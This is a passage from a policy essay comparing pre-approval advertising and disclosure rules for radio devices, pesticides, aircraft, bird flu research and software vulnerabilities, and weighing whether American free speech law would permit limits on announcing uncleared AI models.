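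Lawmakers could borrow the idea of a limited notice. While a model was under review, the developer could state that it existed, what stage the review had reached and how a delay would affect the company's finances, without praising the model or inviting orders. An exemption for everything in a share offering would be too broad, because a developer could use the offering material to advertise a model it was not yet allowed to announce. Anthropic's IPO website, for example, included a road show video with chapters on its products and safety research, and a founders' letter predicting that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach".

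## Radio devices, pesticides and aircraft: showing and selling before certification

Phones, pesticides and airliners all need official approval before customers can use them, but the limits on promoting them before approval differ widely. In the United States, a company can advertise an unapproved phone if it adds a notice, but it generally cannot advertise an unapproved pesticide. The European Union lets companies show products that do not meet its rules at trade fairs, as long as a sign says so. An aircraft maker can advertise and sell an airliner years before a regulator certifies it.

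### A notice instead of silence

Under American law, anything that can give off radio-frequency energy counts as a radio device, including phones, headsets and ordinary computers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tries to keep unauthorised devices away from the public because they could harm their users or interfere with other people's signals. Manufacturers can confirm for themselves that some devices meet the rules, but others, such as phones, need a certificate from an outside body.

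Section 2.803 of title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations forbids anyone to market a radio device before this process is complete. According to eCFR's *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices*, marketing includes advertising a device for sale as well as selling, leasing, importing or shipping it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Marketing of radio frequency devices prior to equipment authorization* (2003) shows that the ban already covered advertising four years before Apple presented the first iPhone.

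The main exception lets a company advertise an unauthorised device or display it at a trade show, as long as a conspicuous notice states that the FCC has not authorised the device and that it "is not, and may not be, offered for sale or lease" until it is authorised. A separate rule, section 2.805, lets the company switch the device on at the show with the same notice, but the company must disable or retrieve it afterwards.

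This combines the required notice with part of the ban on offers, two of the restrictions on AI announcements compared earlier. The public can learn what the device does, what it will cost and when it should arrive, but cannot order it. The rule protects people even if nobody reads the notice, because the company cannot lawfully hand over the device.

The exception covers only devices that the FCC could authorise under its current rules, under a waiver, or under rules it has adopted but not yet brought into force. A company therefore can't advertise a device that has no prospect of approval. This condition would be hard to apply to AI. An engineer can usually tell in advance whether a phone uses a permitted frequency, but a developer may have to test a model to find out whether it can meet the safety conditions.

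In a July 2026 order, the FCC tightened the rule by extending the definition of marketing to listings on online marketplaces that also provide services such as storage, billing or packaging. It also proposed an outright ban on marketing unauthorised devices on its Covered List, which names equipment it considers a threat to national security.

### Orders from consumers

Until 2021, a manufacturer could sell an unauthorised device to a shop or wholesaler on condition that the FCC later authorised it, but could not make the same deal with an ordinary customer. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, petitioned the FCC in June 2020 to change this, arguing that the rules slowed new products.

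The FCC agreed, explaining in the Federal Register (2021) that products had begun to reach buyers through online marketplaces and that some developers relied on early customers for money and evidence of demand. In a 1997 order, the FCC had already referred to an earlier proposal to let companies announce, advertise and offer any radio device before authorisation if they warned buyers in writing.

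A company can now take conditional orders from the public. It must tell each buyer prominently that delivery depends on FCC authorisation, and what it will owe them if authorisation fails, including any refund. It must also explain that FCC rules do not settle the buyer's other legal rights. The buyer still can't receive the device until the FCC process is complete.

Shops can receive some radio devices before certification so that they are ready for the launch. An accredited laboratory must first finish testing the device, and the maker must have applied for certification. Each box carries a temporary label forbidding anyone to deliver, display or operate the device. The manufacturer or other first seller keeps legal ownership and must be able to retrieve every unit if the application fails. A company can import up to 12,000 units of a device for this purpose, three times as many as the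 FCC first proposed. All 17 filings the FCC received broadly supported the change.

Conditional orders give a company more to lose from a failed test. If it takes 100,000 orders at $500 each and promises refunds, a failure means returning $50 million. This is less worrying for a phone than for an AI model, because radio limits are mostly numerical and a laboratory can measure whether the phone meets them. An AI developer that judges its own safeguards can more easily persuade itself that the result is good enough.

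Companies do not always make conditional sales before certification, even when the rules allow them. Apple showed its Vision Pro headset in June 2023, when such sales to consumers were already legal, but used the older notice that the device was not for sale. MacRumors' *Apple Vision Pro Receives FCC Approval Ahead of Launch* (2024) reports that FCC approval came in January 2024, a little over two weeks before customers received the headset.

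### The first iPhone

Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, presented the iPhone on 9 January 2007, nearly six months before it went on sale. According to a transcript of the event, *Macworld 2007*, he said that FCC approval would take a few months and that Apple "thought it'd be better if we introduce this" than leave the introduction to the FCC. Journalists read the documents that the FCC publishes about the devices it authorises.

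This reason was plausible but probably incomplete, because the FCC could already keep the details of an unannounced product confidential for up to 180 days, under an arrangement it had expanded in 2004. TidBITS's *iPhone Seeks to Redefine the Mobile Phone* reported this objection from Glenn Fleishman, one of its editors. He thought Apple had probably used the arrangement for a Wi-Fi base station that it introduced at the same event.

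The later dates support him. According to MacRumors' *3G iPhones and the FCC Myth* (2008), Apple did not submit the iPhone to the FCC until 9 March, two months after Jobs's presentation, and the documents stayed confidential until 17 May. Network Computing's *Apple Gets FCC Approval For iPhone* (2007) reported that the FCC cleared the phone that day. Apple could therefore have kept the filing confidential until about six weeks before the launch.

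Apple had other reasons to announce the iPhone early. The phone required a two-year contract with the mobile network Cingular, so someone who knew in March that it was coming in June had a reason not to sign a long contract with a rival network. Farrell and Saloner described this effect, in which an announcement persuades customers to wait.

Still, Jobs had reason to worry. In September 2025, documents on the FCC's website revealed an unannounced Apple headset, according to MacRumors' *FCC Accidentally Leaks Apple's Next Vision Pro* (2025). A body that reviewed unannounced AI models would hold similar secrets, and publishing one file by mistake could reveal a model while its developer was still forbidden to discuss it.

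It is less certain how Apple displayed the FCC notice for the iPhone in 2007. Apple's press release gave the prices, $499 and $599, and the June launch, but the online copy has no notice (Apple, 2007). The evidence that Apple used one is an undated AppleInsider forum thread, *steve jobs does an illegal phone call*, which quotes the standard wording from beneath the iPhone's picture on Apple's website. This is weak evidence, but the wording matches the rule, and Apple used the same notice for the Vision Pro.

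The thread began by asking whether announcing a price amounts to an offer to sell. An English law student replied that a displayed price only invites customers to make an offer. The answer hardly matters in American radio law, because the ban covers advertising for sale as well as offers, and the notice makes the advertisement lawful. A law on AI announcements that banned only "offers" could lead to the same argument over every published price.

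The public date also made Apple vulnerable to rumours. In May 2007 false reports of a delay sent its shares down sharply, according to The Register's *Apple gets go ahead for iPhone launch* (2007). Apple replied that the phone had passed its FCC certification and would ship in late June as planned. Nothing suggests that the date affected the FCC's review, but the episode shows that announcing a launch date can hurt a company's share price even if the launch isn't delayed.

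### Pesticide advertisements

A notice offers less protection when people can act on an advertisement immediately. A farmer who already owns an approved weedkiller, for example, can try it on a crop it isn't approved for. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore restricts what sellers recommend as well as what they sell.

The federal pesticide law makes it illegal to "offer for sale" an unregistered pesticide, or to sell a registered one with claims that differ substantially from those made at registration. The EPA reads these bans as covering advertisements in any medium open to pesticide users or the general public, according to section 168.22 of title 40 (eCFR, *Statements of Enforcement Policies and Interpretations*). Sellers and distributors may not place or sponsor advertisements that recommend or suggest buying or using an unregistered pesticide. With few exceptions, they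 also may not advertise a registered pesticide for an unregistered use.

The EPA can also allow limited use of a pesticide without full registration, and the advertising rule depends on the kind of permission:

- A company with an experimental permit may not advertise the use under test.
- In an emergency, such as a sudden outbreak of a pest, sellers may advertise an exempted use in media aimed mainly at the affected area. They must name a dealer who stocks the pesticide and include a prominent notice of the limits on its use.
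- If a state has registered a pesticide for a special local need, sellers may advertise that use with a similar notice.

The notice can be printed in type as small as six points, about half the size of the text in most books. A warning that small seems unlikely to stop a hurried reader, so the limits on where sellers can advertise probably have more effect.

A state or federal agency that obtains an emergency permission for a pesticide from the EPA may notify eligible users directly, through user groups, dealers and other channels, so farmers don't have to rely on advertisements alone, according to CustomsMobile's *User notification; advertising*. This resembles the suggestion that a government, rather than the developer, should warn the public about a dangerous AI model. Direct notification works for pesticides because the agency knows roughly who needs the information, such as the growers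 of one crop in one state. A warning about attacks on software would have to reach a much broader audience.

A company could also challenge the EPA's rule in court by arguing that an advertisement is not an offer. Congress banned offers for sale, and the EPA extended the ban to advertisements through its own interpretation. Lawmakers who wanted to restrict the advertising of AI models would do better to mention advertising explicitly in the statute, as the FCC does in its definition of marketing.

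Even under this strict rule, a chemical company can presumably still report that it has developed a new insecticide and applied to register it, as long as it doesn't encourage anyone to buy or use the product. But a glowing account of field trials, published where farmers will read it, may encourage them to buy or use it without explicitly recommending it.

The pesticide rule fits released AI models better than unreleased ones, because nobody can follow a recommendation to use a model that only its developer has. But if a company advertised an existing chatbot for calculating drug doses without testing it for that purpose, a nurse could try it the same day. A rule that applied only to new models would not cover that advertisement.

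### Signs at European trade fairs

European product laws often include a right to show unfinished products. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a recent example. It sets security requirements for connected devices and software. Most of these requirements are due to apply from December 2027.

Under Article 4, national governments may not stop a company from presenting or using a non-compliant product, including a prototype, at a trade fair, exhibition, demonstration or similar event. The company must display a visible sign stating that the product does not comply and will not go on the market until it does. Older EU laws on machinery and radio equipment contain similar provisions.

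The American and European rules have nearly the same effect. The FCC bans marketing before certification but makes an exception for a labelled display, while the EU forbids its member states to interfere with the display. The European rule gives a company more certainty at a trade fair, but it was designed for exhibition stands. It is unclear whether a launch video that millions of people watch at home would count as a "similar event".

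The Cyber Resilience Act goes further for software. A company may let people use unfinished, non-compliant software for as long as testing requires, again with a visible sign. This exception excludes software that is a safety component under other EU laws, but it sets no maximum number of testers. A similar exception in an AI law could let a developer release a model to millions of people and call it a test, much as OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". The Cyber Resilience Act itself would not cover many chatbots, because it mostly excludes services that run only on the provider's own computers.

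### The 777X, sold in 2013

Aircraft makers can sell an uncertified model without a notice or sign. Boeing launched the 777X, a large long-haul airliner, at the Dubai Airshow in November 2013 with 259 orders and commitments from four airlines, including 150 from Emirates. It planned to deliver the first in 2020.

The aircraft made its first flight only in January 2020. In May 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, refused to let Boeing begin an important stage of the certification tests, partly because the aircraft had pitched without a command from the pilots during a test flight. The FAA told Boeing not to expect certification before the middle or end of 2023. Boeing postponed the first delivery several times. In October 2025 it moved the date to 2027, and a month later Emirates ordered another 65 of the aircraft.

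Selling airliners before certification makes sense. A new airliner costs billions of dollars to develop, so before spending the money, a manufacturer wants to know that airlines will buy it. Airlines need years to plan their routes, hire crews and arrange loans. They also employ engineers and lawyers who understand that an order is conditional on certification, so an early sale is unlikely to mislead them about the aircraft's status.

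The 777X is evidence that a public launch date need not force a regulator to hurry. Boeing missed its original date by years, and the FAA had the power to make it wait. But the FAA had unusually strong reasons to be strict in 2021, because it had approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of those planes had crashed within five months of each other.

### The promise to Southwest

The 737 MAX was an update of Boeing's 737 NG airliner with larger, more efficient engines. Boeing launched it in 2011 to compete with Airbus. That December, Southwest Airlines ordered 150, more than five years before the FAA certified the aircraft.

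In its final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older model. The discount would have totaled $150 million on the original order. Simulator sessions are expensive for an airline because pilots in training aren't flying passengers, and Southwest flew only 737s.

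Meanwhile, Boeing was adding a system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The new engines had changed how the aircraft handled, and MCAS was meant to make it handle more like the 737 NG. The FAA might require more training if it saw MCAS as an important new function. The table shows how Boeing dealt with both issues before certification.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
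| December 2011 | Southwest orders the MAX, and Boeing promises the discount |
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judges the result catastrophic |
| June 2013 | Boeing employees note that presenting MCAS as new could lead to more certification work and training, and propose describing it to outsiders as part of an existing system |
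| July 2014 | Boeing announces that pilots of the 737 NG will not need a simulator course |
| March 2016 | Boeing asks the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agrees |
| August 2016 | The FAA provisionally accepts computer-based training without a simulator |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft caused MCAS to push down the noses of a Lion Air plane and an Ethiopian Airlines plane. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

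The committee concluded that Boeing's financial interest in avoiding simulator training had made it less open with the FAA, airlines and pilots, and had compromised safety. The 2013 note is the strongest evidence for this because it directly links the description of MCAS to the amount of training. Federal prosecutors later quoted a 2014 email in which Boeing's chief technical pilot feared being blamed for costing the company tens of millions of dollars if the FAA required more training. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

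Boeing would have wanted to avoid simulator training even without the Southwest discount, because it had made minimal training a goal of the whole programme and was offering it to every airline. The evidence therefore does not show that the discount alone caused any of these decisions. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, though much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. It is also uncertain whether simulator training would have prevented the crashes. The more basic fault was a system that could act repeatedly on one bad sensor. Boeing eventually recommended simulator training in January 2020, and the FAA required it before the MAX could fly passengers again.

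The promise to Southwest was more dangerous than an ordinary delivery date. A manufacturer with a deadline loses money if tests take too long, but it can still accept whatever the tests show. Boeing stood to lose money if the FAA reached a particular conclusion about safety, so it had a reason to influence that conclusion, and the easiest way was to say less about MCAS.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake by promising a large customer, before testing, to cut the price if its next model refused more than 1% of the customer's requests. If testers then recommended a stricter filter that pushed refusals above 1%, the developer would have to cut its price to follow their advice. Banning orders before clearance would prevent such promises, but also cut off money that developers use to build models. Lawmakers could instead forbid only contract terms that penalise a developer for adding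 a safeguard or accepting a reviewer's decision.

A rule about public announcements would have covered only part of what Boeing did. A ban on safety claims before certification might have applied to the 2014 statement that pilots would not need a simulator, but Boeing had signed its contract with Southwest more than two years earlier. The discount was a term of that private contract, so a regulator would have had to read the contract to find it.

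## Bird flu research and software flaws: holding back dangerous findings

Some findings are dangerous as soon as the wrong people learn them, such as the mutations that let a virus spread through the air, or a flaw in the software on millions of phones. In the best-known biological case, officials tried to hold back the details of a result that its discoverer had already announced. Security researchers usually keep quiet about a flaw from the start and set a date for announcing it.

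### Bird flu that spread through the air

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily between people. That year two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam mutated H5N1 and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread on its own. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison put a mutated H5N1 surface protein onto the virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic. Knowing which mutations let the virus spread this way could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in poultry, but it could also help someone make one.

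Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and New Scientist soon reported that five mutations had been enough. The teams submitted their papers to Science and Nature in October. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, reviewed the papers only after that.

In December the board recommended removing key details. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. It objected mainly to the methods sections and wanted only selected scientists to see the full versions. The advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed, and the journals held the papers back.

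The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but only after further scientific review and revision.

The board had decided that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research. It had also seen unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and NIH explained that the findings applied directly to flu surveillance. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credited the decision partly to his explanation that viruses already in circulation needed very few further mutations to spread this way. Fouchier had meanwhile corrected a widespread false belief that his virus killed ferrets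 that caught it through the air, which people had no way to check without access to the paper.

The law also limited the board's options. CTV News reported that American export controls would have made it impossible to share the removed details, even with scientists who needed them. One member said the board would have preferred to keep its original advice. The board therefore reversed its advice partly because withholding the details would have left health officials without information about the mutations, and not only because it judged publication safe.

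Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Science published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence.

### What was left to protect

By December 2011 anyone who followed the news knew that a laboratory had made H5N1 spread between mammals, and roughly how. The board could still withhold the full list of mutations and the laboratory procedures. This was worth doing, because instructions for making the virus are far more useful than the knowledge that it can be made, and a third of the voting members still thought Fouchier's paper should not appear in that form. But some experts had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread this way, and Fouchier had already settled that question at the conference in Malta. A review before the conference could have considered whether to withhold the result as well as the methods.

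The American government now tries to intervene before research produces a result. On 20 July 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced a 2024 policy. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the United States and for certain research abroad, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Clemson University's summary for its researchers (2026) lists seven outcomes that the policy covers, including making an agent more transmissible and changing which species it infects. Both ferret studies would therefore probably have lost their funding under this policy.

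NIH (2026) kept all potentially covered research paused until it could set its own requirements and promised guidance within 120 days. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

Congress could not easily copy this approach for AI, because the leading developers pay for their own training runs. The nearest equivalent would limit the training of dangerous models rather than their announcement.

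### Ninety days to repair a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in software usually reports it privately to the company responsible and publishes the details after the company has fixed it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. In its older form, the company chose the publication date. Google researchers worked this way for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products.

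The team therefore gives companies a 90-day deadline. Between 2021 and November 2026, if a company released a repair in time, Project Zero waited another 30 days for users to install it and then published the details. If the company missed the deadline, the team published anyway, though it could allow 14 more days when a repair was nearly ready. By July 2025 it had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them before a repair was available. One company responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero picked these examples itself, but they suggest that a deadline makes companies act faster.

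In July 2025 the team began a trial of early notices. Willis (2025) explained that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the company's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. A phone contains software from many companies, and a chip maker's repair protects users only after the phone maker passes it on. Phone makers can learn from the notice that a repair should be coming.

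Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists a flaw in the software that Samsung phones use to decode images. The table shows the flaw's timetable. The dates for the notice, the publication of details and the deadline follow from Project Zero's rules, and the other dates come from the list.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Project Zero reports the flaw privately to Samsung |
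| About 8 September | It announces that a flaw exists, without technical details |
| 7 October | Samsung repairs the flaw |
| 28 October | The repair reaches the first phone known to have it, a Galaxy S24 Ultra |
| 6 November | Project Zero may publish the details, 30 days after the repair |
| 30 November | The deadline would have expired if Samsung had done nothing |

### Whether the early notice helps attackers

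In an online discussion of *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the commenter woodruffw objected that a small, stable open-source project may make fewer than ten security-relevant changes in 90 days. Attackers who know a fix is coming can watch for those changes, work out which one is the fix, and attack users who have not installed it.

Willis had already answered that the notice is "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It leaves out technical details and attack code, and everyone knows that complex software has flaws.

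This answer works well for a single notice about a large product, but less well when many notices concern the same component. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unrepaired flaws still within their deadlines, and 25 of them were in Apple's software for decoding images. An attacker could reasonably conclude that this software was a good place to look for flaws. Deciding where to look may be most of a skilled searcher's work. Project Zero (2026) reported that one of its researchers took less than two days to find a serious flaw in a Dolby audio decoder.

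The list also lets the public see which companies are slow to fix flaws. Six more flaws were still unfixed after their deadlines, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### Shorter deadlines because of AI

Coordinated disclosure works best when nobody else finds the flaw before the deadline, and AI has made it more likely that someone will. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand says he reported a flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher had agreed with the distributors of Linux, a widely used operating system, to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people found and published the same class of flaw within hours. Anand also used a language model to turn a published fix into a working attack in 30 minutes.

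Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish details of every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the company had repaired it. The team plans to shorten the wait to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. It no longer waits an extra 30 days after a repair, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its repair almost immediately. It will continue to publish its early notices.

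Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027, it will allow 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. It will also wait 30 days instead of 45 after a repair before sharing full details. These changes shorten the longest normal wait from 135 days to 75.

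Project Zero's new periods would have changed when the details of the Samsung flaw came out. With 90 days, they would have come out on 30 November, later than under the old rule, because Samsung was fairly quick. With 60 days, they would have come out on 31 October, three days after the repair is first known to have reached a phone. With 30 days, they would have come out on 1 October, six days before Samsung's first repair. Samsung might have worked faster with less time, which is the purpose of the change.

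Companies told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers, and that those unable to meet it might stop trying. They also feared having to repair flaws Project Zero had reported before more serious ones. The team phased in the change partly for these reasons. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that the people who maintain software will eventually burn out.

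The volume of reports makes this a serious worry. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes security company Tuskira's study of flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Over about nine weeks, the model produced roughly 25 verified findings a day, while maintainers visibly repaired about one and a half a day. The true number of repairs was probably higher, since some maintainers repair flaws without saying so, but a shorter deadline would not give them more time to work.

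### Existence, capability and method

An announcement can reveal that something exists, what it can do, or how to make or use it. Project Zero's notices reveal that a flaw exists but not how to exploit it. The bird flu board objected to publishing the methods but not to the news that the experiments had worked.

| | Bird flu | Software flaw | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A laboratory has a new strain of H5N1 | A product has an unrepaired flaw | A developer has trained a new model |
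| Capability | The strain spreads between ferrets through the air | The flaw lets an attacker take over a phone | The model can build working attacks on a browser |
| Method | The mutations and laboratory procedures | The faulty code and a program that exploits it | The training technique, or the steps of an attack |

The more an announcement surprises people, the more they learn from it. A rival learns very little from the existence of a new AI model, since everyone assumes that the leading developers are always training one. An attacker learns even less, because they cannot use the model.

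An announcement matters most to a rival when it reveals a new capability. In a hypothetical example, a developer could spend $100 million on research that would earn $300 million if it worked. The developer thinks the chance of success is 20%, so the expected return is $60 million (0.2 × $300 million), and it does not try. Then a competitor announces a model with the ability that the research was meant to produce. The competitor keeps its method secret, but the developer now puts its own chance at 60%. The expected return rises to $180 million, and the research becomes worth paying for. Announcing a score a few points above the last model's would change the estimate much less.

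Attackers usually cannot train a frontier model, so a claim about a model's capabilities helps them less than it helps rival developers. It may still give attackers ideas to try on models already on sale, as OpenAI's disclosure of Astra's single-file attack could have done.

Two graduates could copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had published a description of how it built the model. Developers now have strong commercial reasons to keep their training methods from rivals, so a law is hardly needed for those. They have less reason to hide how a model broke into something, even though that information helps attackers, and an impressive attack also makes good publicity. Anthropic did hold back its reports on unrepaired flaws, but no law on announcements required it to.

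A rule copied from coordinated disclosure would therefore let a developer say that a model exists and broadly what it can do, which defenders need to know, and would delay only the details of attacks. This would deal with most of the danger from attackers but do almost nothing to slow a race, because rivals react mainly to capability.

### A deadline is not clearance

Project Zero publishes a flaw on a fixed date even if the company has done nothing to fix it. An AI developer under a clearance rule would have no such deadline. It would stay silent until a reviewer was satisfied, which might never happen, and delaying its safety work would prolong the silence. Most developers would want to finish so that they could advertise, but one that preferred to use a dangerous model internally and tell nobody would have a legal excuse for doing so.

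The bird flu dispute shows how a pause can last longer than planned when nothing forces it to end. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. Project Zero also makes exceptions to its deadline. It extended the deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that were very hard to fix. But it records each exception publicly, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts only five in 12 years.

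Project Zero also mostly reports flaws in other companies' products, so it has little to gain from hiding them. An AI developer would have to report the dangers it discovers in its own product, which it wants to sell.

Publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm once users have installed a patch. But patching flaws doesn't remove an AI model's ability to find new ones, and rivals may build models with the same ability within months. Delaying the announcement of such a model therefore protects people only if someone has warned them to use the time to secure their systems.

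## Whether a ban on announcements would survive free speech law

Under the First Amendment, American courts would probably strike down a total ban on discussing uncleared AI models but uphold a requirement to give a short notice. A ban on offering a model would be much easier to defend if the law also barred the developer from releasing it.

### Stopping speech in advance

A prior restraint stops a statement before anyone hears it, whereas a law that punishes a false statement afterwards leaves the speaker free to risk making it. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes its test from that case. The government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable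 damage", a phrase from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion.

The government rarely meets this test. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court ruled on it. The leak about Claude Mythos Preview could similarly have defeated an order against announcing that model.

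A benchmark score is much less dangerous than a bomb design because it contains no instructions. The government would have a stronger case for stopping a developer from publishing a working attack on unpatched software.

Courts are more tolerant of licensing systems, where a speaker needs an official's permission, if the law includes safeguards. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A ban on announcing a system until it is cleared, with no deadline for clearance, would not meet the requirement for a prompt decision. Even the 60 days that the American AI Security Act would allow for a review is a long time to hold back a warning.

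### When an announcement is commercial speech

Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court defined it as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". OpenAI's post of 26 June 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol mostly fits this definition because it included prices and a promise of general availability. OpenAI's warning of 7 August about Astra does not fit, because OpenAI offered nothing for sale in it and was telling network defenders about a danger.

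If a court treated the warning as ordinary speech, a ban on it would face strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that the ban served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means (Congressional Research Service, *Freedom of Speech and Press*, 2014).

A company cannot gain full protection for an advertisement just by mentioning a public debate in it. But on the day it decided *Central Hudson*, the Supreme Court gave electricity companies full protection for direct comments on public issues. Dario Amodei disclosed in an essay on AI policy that Anthropic had delayed its next training run. A rule of full silence might have forbidden that disclosure, and Anthropic could have argued that it was not advertising.

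### The Central Hudson test

*Central Hudson* arose from a fuel shortage. In 1973 New York's utility regulator ordered electricity companies to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and in 1977 it extended the ban although the shortage had eased. One company sued and won. The Supreme Court asked four questions, which courts still use for commercial speech:

1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the government may ban it.
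2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary? In a 1989 case the Court explained that this means a reasonable fit, not the mildest rule imaginable.

Suppose a law had forbidden OpenAI from publishing its post on GPT-5.6 Sol until an outside body cleared the model. The post concerned a lawful activity, since no law required the model itself to be cleared. The government could ban any claim in the post that was actually misleading, but a claim can be true even if the tests are unfinished.

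The government's interest in preventing cyberattacks is clearly substantial. Its interest in slowing the race between developers is harder to defend, because the law would work by keeping true information from rivals and investors who might act on it. The Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted drug companies' use of records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, partly because it feared that well-informed salespeople would persuade doctors to prescribe expensive brands. The Court held that a state may not hinder speech for being persuasive.

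The government would also struggle to show that a ban on announcements directly advances safety. In *Central Hudson* the Court accepted that advertising increases demand for electricity, but it called the effect of advertising on the fairness of electricity rates "highly speculative". The evidence that announcements make AI developers careless is closer to the evidence about rates. OpenAI's forecasters expected less acceleration from a quieter GPT-4 launch, but OpenAI did not publish their figures. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, secrecy makes almost no difference when there are five teams.

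New York lost because its ban covered too much. For example, it stopped the company from advertising heat pumps, which could have saved energy. A ban on OpenAI's post would similarly have suppressed the news that Sol could find flaws in two major browsers, and defenders could use that news.

The government would also have to explain why it had not tried a measure that restricted less speech. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result in *Central Hudson* but wanted stronger protection for advertisers, wrote that if people use too much air conditioning, the state should regulate thermostats instead of banning the advertisements. Congress could similarly require a minimum testing period for AI systems or forbid their early release.

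The Court left room for bans during an emergency, because New York no longer claimed to be in one. A temporary order about one dangerous model would therefore be easier to defend than a permanent rule for all models.

### Offering a model that no one may supply

The government may ban an advertisement for an illegal sale. In 1973 the Supreme Court let Pittsburgh bar a newspaper from listing jobs under "male" and "female" headings, because the law already barred employers from discriminating by sex. A ban on offering uncleared AI models would have the same defence only if the law barred developers from supplying them.

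Federal law does not generally make it illegal to offer an uncleared model. The executive order of June 2026 rejected mandatory preclearance. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) objects that this rejection means nothing if uncleared models can suddenly face severe restrictions after launch, and the Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". But informal pressure does not make an offer illegal. While the export controls on Claude Fable 5 were in force, however, an offer of access did propose an illegal transaction if it was made to a foreigner, though not if it was made to an American.

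If Congress passed the American AI Security Act, developers could not release a model during the government's review. Four statements that a company might make during that time would then have different legal positions:

- "Subscribe and start using it today" proposes an illegal release, so the government could ban it.
- "Order now, and we will supply it if it passes" proposes a lawful sale, because the customer gets nothing before clearance.
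- "We expect to release it in March" describes a lawful plan if the review will be over by then.
- "We have built this model, and it can break into a browser" need not propose a sale at all, and building the model was lawful.

The part of a ban on offers that is easiest to defend is also the least useful, because a ban on release would already prevent immediate access.

Congress could not avoid the problem by making the announcement itself illegal. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Colorado law against trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity in therapy. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, but the counsellor who sued only talked to her clients. The Court held, by 8 votes to 1, that the lower courts should have examined the law much more strictly. The Court also confirmed that the government can restrict speech promoting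 the sale of contraband, but only because such speech is closely tied to conduct that is separately illegal.

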